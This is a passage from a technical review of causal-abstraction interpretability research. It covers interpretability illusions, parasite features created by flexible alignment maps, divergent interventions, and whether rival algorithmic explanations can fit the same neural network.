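Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometric argument but reject the word "illusion". Activations vary across inputs in certain directions, and nothing makes these perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. So a faithful direction will usually have an ignored component too, and removing that component can weaken a correct swap.

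The counterexample is the direction of h₃ in the copying network, which splits into a part that the network ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Applying the swap formula to the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore count h₃ as an illusion, even though it is the one unit that carries the number.

The counterexample works only because the remainder is shorter than length one. A swap along a subspace normally uses a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the objection. The diagonal also passes the test after rescaling, because the network has a single output and all remainders point the same way. The copying network is too small for the test to distinguish h₃ from the diagonal. Makelov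 and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions exchange roles.

The objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward direction switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves 91.6% of the problems. By comparison, IIA in their own work on Alpaca was around 85%, even on changed questions. They take this to mean that the search in GPT-2 found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that IIA is too strict here, because several components contribute to the choice of name and three with this much influence would together change it. That is a fair defence of the softer measure, but a researcher who requires a high IIA would not have accepted this direction as an inner node.

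The two sides of this disagreement overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Researchers still disagree about whether a successful swap through a normally idle direction reveals something about the network or only about the intervention. The exchange also left open whether such directions can reach a high IIA in a real model.

### Features that borrow a direction the model does use

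*Parasite Features*, by Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and others, takes up both questions. It starts with an English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose someone adds a neuron that is 1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, the model's behaviour doesn't change. Yet replacing the value along a diagonal between this neuron and the direction for verb number with the value from "The woman next to the counter" can make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are".

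A parasite feature is an apparent inner node that an alignment map makes by joining two directions that are causally independent in the model. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and the other is a steering direction, which changes the output when the activation is moved along it. The model may still use both directions. For example, if the map joins a gender direction to a number direction, the model may use gender elsewhere to choose "he" or "she", and it uses the number direction all the time. Interpretability illusions, which involve idle directions, are therefore a special case of parasite features.

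The definition is imprecise because it relies on causal independence, which the researchers don't define exactly. They offer two conditions that they believe are enough in general. The properties must be unrelated in the training data, as subject gender and verb number are, and moving along one direction must not shift the point at which moving along the other changes the output.

### How a linear map joins the two directions

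A linear swap of one coordinate always has the form

$$h^{*}=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where r is the direction along which the swap reads the difference between source and base, and w is the direction along which it writes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general invertible linear map requires only that r · w = 1. If the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s are perpendicular, the map can read along d and write along d + λs, with λ as large as it likes.

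The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which such a map exists.

1. Moving past a threshold δ_steer along the steering direction makes the model give one output, and moving past −δ_steer makes it give the other.
2. Along the discriminative direction, the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than δ_disc away from it.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are compact enough to satisfy

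$$\frac{m+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}<\frac{g}{q}.$$

Here m is the furthest any ordinary input lies from zero along the steering direction, g is the smallest distance between any ordinary input and a steering threshold, and q is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction.

For perpendicular directions, the inequality means that a suitable λ exists. Suppose one class lies between 2.5 and 3.5 on the discriminative coordinate and the other between −3.5 and −2.5. On the steering coordinate, all inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the thresholds are 1 and −1. The left side of the inequality is then 0.24 and the right side is 0.8, so any λ between these values works. With λ = 0.5, a swap between classes moves the steering coordinate by at least 2.5, which takes it well past the threshold. A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.5, which is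 too little to change the output.

Rotations need stricter conditions because they can't amplify. In the opening example, the swap transferred half of the difference between the inputs, and no rotation can transfer more than half. The corresponding theorem for rotations therefore requires δ_disc to exceed m + δ_steer, and it also limits the spread of each class along both directions. If the discriminative coordinate in the last example shrank to a fifth of its size, a linear map could compensate with a λ five times as large, but no rotation would work. (The published proof for rotations subtracts the steering direction where its own definitions call for adding it. Changing the sign repairs the argument.)

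Like the theorem on unrestricted maps, both proofs also require the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, though neither lists this condition. The opening example doesn't meet it, which is why its IIA was 75% and not 100%.

### Making gender control the verb

The researchers tried this in Pythia-1b with real sentences instead of an added neuron. All subjects were singular, so the correct verb was always singular, but the invented algorithm required a plural verb after a feminine subject. They trained each alignment map on 400 pairs and tested it on 50 new ones, intervening at the last token of the subject.

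They compared a one-dimensional rotation with a slightly more flexible map, which they call rotation+linear. This map rotates the layer, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates. In practice they only let the linear map stretch the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes, but even that lets the reading and writing directions differ.

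The researchers report log-odds rather than IIA because many verbs can continue a sentence. This score measures how far the swap shifts probability towards the intended verb form. In Pythia-1b, rotation+linear had a strong effect across layers, and rotations had a weaker but noticeable one. The best layer of Qwen2-1.5B scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with rotation+linear, or factors of about 8 and 17 in the odds. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. English has no rule tying a verb's number to its subject's gender, so the rotation in GPT-2 medium may also have found a parasite, though the researchers leave this open.

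A second invented task tested whether the topic of a review could control its sentiment. The prompts had the form "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", and the map had to make "positive" more likely for entertainment and "negative" more likely for food. On nouns and adjectives that were not used to train the map, swaps between the topics made the intended word about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Testing on new words therefore doesn't expose this kind of false alignment, although it did expose the one in the random Pythia model. Swaps within a topic should have changed nothing, but they also strengthened the word for that topic.

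Nobody would propose either algorithm as an explanation of a language model, so these cases are harmless in themselves. But a false inner node could mislead researchers in tasks where it looks reasonable.

### The carry digit

The carry looks like a reasonable inner node for two-digit addition, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a candidate in its benchmark. The proposed algorithm adds the units, adds the tens, and records whether the units add up to more than 9. If they do, it adds one to the tens.

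If the base prompt is "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and the source prompt asks for 18 + 11, which has no carry, then copying the source's carry of 0 into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such additions correctly, but rotations cannot reliably find the carry in it. The published DAS score for the carry node was 65%.

*Parasite Features* reports that rotation+linear succeeds, with an IIA of at least 96.6% on new problems at layer 20 after training on 34,400 pairs. A researcher who tried this slightly more flexible map after the rotation alone had failed would naturally conclude that the carry had been in the network all along.

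The researchers then kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained the swap to change the answer by a number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With n = 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible algorithm has a carry worth 3, yet every choice of n also reached an IIA of at least 96.6%. Like the random-label controls, this tests whether the search can fit nonsense, but it changes what the node does to the output instead of how it depends on the input. The high IIA for 10 is therefore no evidence of a real carry, though the alignment could still be correct, since a search that can fit anything could also fit a real carry.

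### Looking at the plane

Rotation+linear works in a plane, so one can plot what it finds. The researchers moved randomly chosen test prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the answer changed. In the plane for the carry, ordinary prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal. Moving a prompt far enough along the other diagonal added or subtracted 10 from the answer. Both groups lay in the middle zone, where the answer stayed the same.

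If the plane held the carry, moving a prompt with a carry to a point where prompts without one normally lie should lower its answer by 10, but the move had no effect. The drawing for gender and verb number showed the same crossed diagonals. In a control with ordinary number agreement, singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions for singular and plural verbs, respectively.

The drawings suggest testing a learned direction by swapping the whole plane at once instead of one coordinate in it. If the plane holds the node, the swap also copies the node's value from the source. In the opening example, copying both coordinates gives (3, −1) and the output stays False, so the apparent node fails the test. Swapping GPT-2's entire feed-forward part is a larger version of the same test. The test cannot help when the steering direction already carries the source's answer and the algorithm predicts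 that answer, because copying the plane then produces a match anyway.

### Removing the plane

A successful swap shows that changing a direction is enough to change the answer. Ablation tests whether a network needs part of its state by removing that part and letting the run continue. The researchers removed the carry plane from Llama's activations at layer 20 and compared the result with that of removing random planes.

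| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by rotation+linear | 98.8% |
| A random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Removing the plane lowers accuracy slightly more than removing a random plane does, but far less than losing the carry should. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that lost the carry at this point and treated every sum as having none would be right only about 55% of the time.

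As the researchers acknowledge, the result doesn't fully establish that Llama doesn't use the plane, because language models can compensate for a missing part. A second copy of the carry elsewhere could have the same effect. Ablation doesn't help with the gender task, because the model doesn't perform that task.

Other evidence fits the view that the swap acts on a finished sum. The same model combines the two numbers at layer 18, two layers before the swap. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there that build up the sum from repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A model that adds in this way need not compute a carry as a separate step. The swap at layer 20 could then succeed by using a direction that shifts the sum by a constant. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Llama could still represent a carry non-linearly or elsewhere.

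### Activations that no input produces

In the opening example, no input produces the activations (0, 2). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an intervention divergent when it produces activations outside the range that inputs of the intended class produce. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence, in directions that do not affect later layers, from pernicious divergence, which activates a "hidden pathway". A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the output after the intervention.

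*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects to rejecting swaps that move too far from ordinary activations, because this distance measures harmless and pernicious divergence alike. In the copying network, the correct swap lies farther from ordinary activations than the diagonal swap does. Ordinary activations there have the form (t, 0, t). The correct swap of h₃ from 5 into 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest ordinary activations, while the diagonal swap gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 away. The correct swap's divergence is harmless because the network ignores h₁.

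Parasite features make distance even less useful, because ordinary inputs can also activate their steering direction. Suppose the two coordinates of the opening example stand for gender and number, and sentences with feminine plural subjects lie at (3, 2). A linear map that reads gender and writes along (1, 0.5) then moves "the man" from (−3, −1) to exactly (3, 2), where "the women" would normally be. The resulting activations look normal, but they were produced in the wrong way, because a difference in gender alone changed the number.

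### Which trees a steering direction can imitate

The carry is easy to imitate because its effect on the answer is simple. Adding or subtracting 10 works for any sum, so the parasite does not need the rest of the algorithm. The inner nodes of hierarchical equality are harder to imitate because the effect of changing the left equality depends on the right pair. Changing it from False to True makes the answer True if the right pair is equal and False if it is not. A direction that only pushes the answer towards True therefore has the same 75% limit as linear swaps in the last layer of the equality networks.

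In layer 1, the trained equality networks scored 0.97 with two coordinates per node, so a direction that only steers the answer can't explain their score. An alignment to a step the network doesn't use would need a steering direction whose effect reverses depending on whether the right pair is equal. In a network with such a direction, later layers already combine it with the right pair's equality, which is much of what the tree requires.

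## Can different trees fit the same network?

Two trees can fit the same network without contradicting each other. In the wider equality networks that Geiger and colleagues tested, for example, the both-equalities and left-equality trees each reached an IIA of 0.99. This is expected, because the left-equality tree is the both-equalities tree with one node dropped.

Renaming a node also makes no difference to the test results. One tree may store whether w = x and another whether w ≠ x, with the last step adjusted to match. Both trees predict the same answer after every swap, so no experiment could distinguish them.

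### Two trees that disagree

The formulas a ∧ (b ∨ c) and (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) give the same answer for all truth values, but they describe different steps. The first, the factored tree, has inner nodes a and (b ∨ c). The second, the expanded tree, has inner nodes (a ∧ b) and (a ∧ c).

The answer is 0 for both the base input (a, b, c) = (1,0,0) and the source input (0,1,0). If a location holds b ∨ c, the swap brings in 1, and the answer should become 1 because a is 1 in the base input. If the same location holds a ∧ b, the swap brings in 0 and the answer should stay 0. These predictions conflict, so at least one tree must be wrong about that location.

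Both trees can still pass if they use different groups of units. Suppose a layer has four units that hold a, its copy a′, b and c, and the later layers compute (a ∧ b) ∨ (a′ ∧ c).

| Tree | Inner node | Units to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | a | a and a′ |
| | b ∨ c | b and c |
| Expanded | a ∧ b | a and b |
| | a ∧ c | a′ and c |

For both trees, every swap, single or double, now gives the answer the tree predicts. But this layer only holds copies of the inputs, which can imitate the nodes of either tree. It has not computed b ∨ c, a ∧ b or a ∧ c.

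One layer later, the network holds only a ∧ b and a ∧ c. The expanded tree still passes there, but the factored tree fails under any alignment map, however flexible. The inputs (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) produce the same activations at this layer, so copying from one must have the same effect as copying from the other. But when the base input is (1,0,0), the factored tree predicts 1 for the first source and 0 for the second. Over all 64 pairs of inputs, no map can match the predictions for b ∨ c on more than 52 pairs (81%), the same score as a location with no influence on the output.

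### When do two trees count as the same explanation?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition distinguishes the cases above.

| Pair of trees | Networks they fit |
|---|---|
| The same tree with a node renamed | Exactly the same networks |
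| Both equalities and left equality | Every network that fits the first also fits the second, but not the reverse |
| Factored and expanded | Some networks fit both, and others fit only one |

So two trees aren't equivalent just because one network fits both. The definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If all invertible maps are allowed, the theorem on unrestricted maps implies that nearly every network implements every tree, and the distinctions in the table disappear.

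Sun and Toneva also developed a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. Two sets of activations resemble each other if a linear map can turn one into the other. The score is near 1 if each network resembles the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants, and near 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

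The test was calibrated on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 networks for each algorithm, scores were high when two networks shared an algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a network that sorts and one that counts. On the task of predicting which person receives an object, scores between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit analyses had also found that the two families solve this task differently.

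The test compares networks with each other, so it can't directly show which of two trees a given network follows. For each tree, a researcher could build a set of reference networks that implement it, then check which set the given network resembles.

### The distributive law in trained networks

In their three-pair equality task, Sutter and colleagues planted either the factored or the expanded tree in each network. Here a is true if the second pair of objects matches, b if the first does, and c if the third does. The networks had three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and the two planted nodes filled layer 2, with 12 neurons each. Swapping whole neurons distinguished the planted tree from the absent one, as linear maps did, but reversible maps fitted both trees.

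Layer 2 must have kept more information than the two planted values, because the reversible maps fitted the absent tree and no map could have done so from those values alone. But swapping the planted neurons gave the predicted answer even when the values for the two nodes came from different source inputs. The extra information therefore had no visible effect on the answer in these tests until the reversible map turned it into new activations that affected the answer.

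For networks trained only on the task, with no tree planted, the evidence is mixed, and it remains unknown which tree they follow, if either. Reversible maps again fit both trees almost perfectly. The linear scores favour the factored tree, especially in later layers, where the expanded tree's IIA is close to 0.5. The 75% limit for hierarchical equality doesn't apply here, because a weighted sum can compute "and" and "or" of two values, so this difference isn't an artefact of the last layer. The experiments with smaller reversible maps favour the expanded tree, and Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that these networks may first store its nodes linearly and later switch to a non-linear code. The appendix that reports these results is also inconsistent, since it first says that the factored tree has the higher linear scores in later layers and then that it never scores high there.

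### Counting every explanation of a small network

DAS returns one alignment per search, so it cannot show how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation satisfies the chosen criteria.

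Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it in two ways.

The circuit-first search looks for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then labels each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate. It found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search starts from a formula for XOR and looks for mappings between its inner nodes and groups of neurons that have an IIA of 100%. With only two candidate formulas, it found 159 such mappings, including at least one for each formula.

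The algorithm-first search is the one that resembles DAS, but it swaps whole neurons, tries every mapping instead of learning one, and accepts only perfect scores. Rotations include rearrangements of neurons within a layer, so allowing rotations could add perfect alignments in a layer but not remove any.

The larger count comes from a weaker test, the circuit-first search, which uses no interchange interventions and turns activations into truth values by choosing a threshold. In one circuit, the same second-layer neuron counts as "if the first parent is true, so is the second" with a threshold of 0.151, and as "the first parent is false" with a threshold of 0.397. The 45,543 explanations are therefore weak evidence of how many trees would pass a test with interchange interventions.

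Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training. In the table, "explanation" means a labelled circuit in the first search and a perfect mapping in the second.

| Change | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| One to four logic gates learned at once | Fewer explanations | Fewer explanations |
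| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | Mean stays at about 9.9 |
| Some training inputs made more common than others | More explanations | No significant change |
| Training continued to a very low error | No clear change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

Fewer than 2% of the networks in the width experiment had exactly one perfect mapping. Better training reduced the number of explanations only a little, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several. Learning more gates at once reduced the number further, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. For large networks, the evidence covers only circuits. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

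### How many of these explanations are rivals?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This is a broad definition, and one of their own examples shows how much it includes. For another XOR network, they tested 56 formulas and found 12 perfect mappings for four of them. Two of the four are

$$\neg(p\wedge q)\wedge(p\vee q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((p\wedge q)\vee\neg(p\vee q)\big),$$

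where ¬ means "not". They use the same neurons, and the second merely stores the opposite of "or" where the first stores "or", and "and" where the first stores its opposite. The remaining two formulas add a redundant check of p ∨ q. All four describe the network as computing "and" and "or" and then combining them. A tree with the nodes "only p is true" and "only q is true" would be a real rival, but none of the four has those nodes.

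The choice of location matters more in this example. In each of the two formulas above, neuron 2 of the first layer serves as the "and" node, while either neuron 1 or neuron 3 can serve as the "or" node. Both choices reportedly pass every swap. Consider one swap for each:

- Copying neuron 3 from the run on (0,0) into the run on (0,1) should change the answer from 1 to 0.
- Copying neuron 1 from the run on (0,1) into the run on (0,0) should change the answer from 0 to 1.

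After either swap, neuron 1 has its value for (0,1) and neuron 3 has its value for (0,0). Only neuron 2 differs between the two runs, so it must account for the different answers. Since "and" is false for both (0,1) and (0,0), neuron 2 must hold more than "and", possibly a graded count of true inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for the whole network and show that any part it leaves out has no effect. If neuron 3 is the "or" node, copying neuron 1 from another input should change nothing, but the second swap shows that it can change the answer. The first swap shows the same for neuron 3, so neither mapping would pass. The requirement suits only trees whose nodes determine the answer by themselves. It does not suit the left-equality tree, for example, which needs the rest of the layer to carry y and z.

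Méloux and colleagues think that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. They accept having several working explanations if the goal is only to predict or control a network, but they consider the current criteria too weak for understanding how it reaches its answers. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

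They also doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. They point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. The analogy is weaker for the factored and expanded trees, because swaps at a layer that holds only one tree's nodes can distinguish the two trees.

### Can both trees be true at different levels?

A common reply to non-uniqueness is that several descriptions of one system can all be true if they serve different purposes or omit different details. Méloux and colleagues accept this in general, but say they looked for conflicts while holding the purpose and the method of simplification fixed.

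The both-equalities and left-equality trees can both be right for the same network, since one is a less detailed version of the other. Different trees can also be right for different inputs, as in the combined models of GPT-2 small.

This defence works in a limited way for the layer that holds a, a′, b and c. The factored and expanded trees group the same four units differently, so both are simplified versions of a more detailed tree that has all four as nodes. But the defence supports only the claim that the later layers respond to the copies as they would to b ∨ c or a ∧ b, not the claim that the layer has already computed those results.

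The reply that the two trees are different levels of description fails for the networks with the expanded tree planted. The planted nodes fill layer 2, and swapping them determines the answer. b ∨ c is neither a grouping of those nodes nor a detail within them, because when a is false, both nodes are false whatever b and c are. A reversible map can recover b ∨ c from leftover information and make it control the output. But judging by the swaps, the network's answer doesn't depend on that information, so calling this a second level of description would mean counting something the network doesn't use as a step of its computation.
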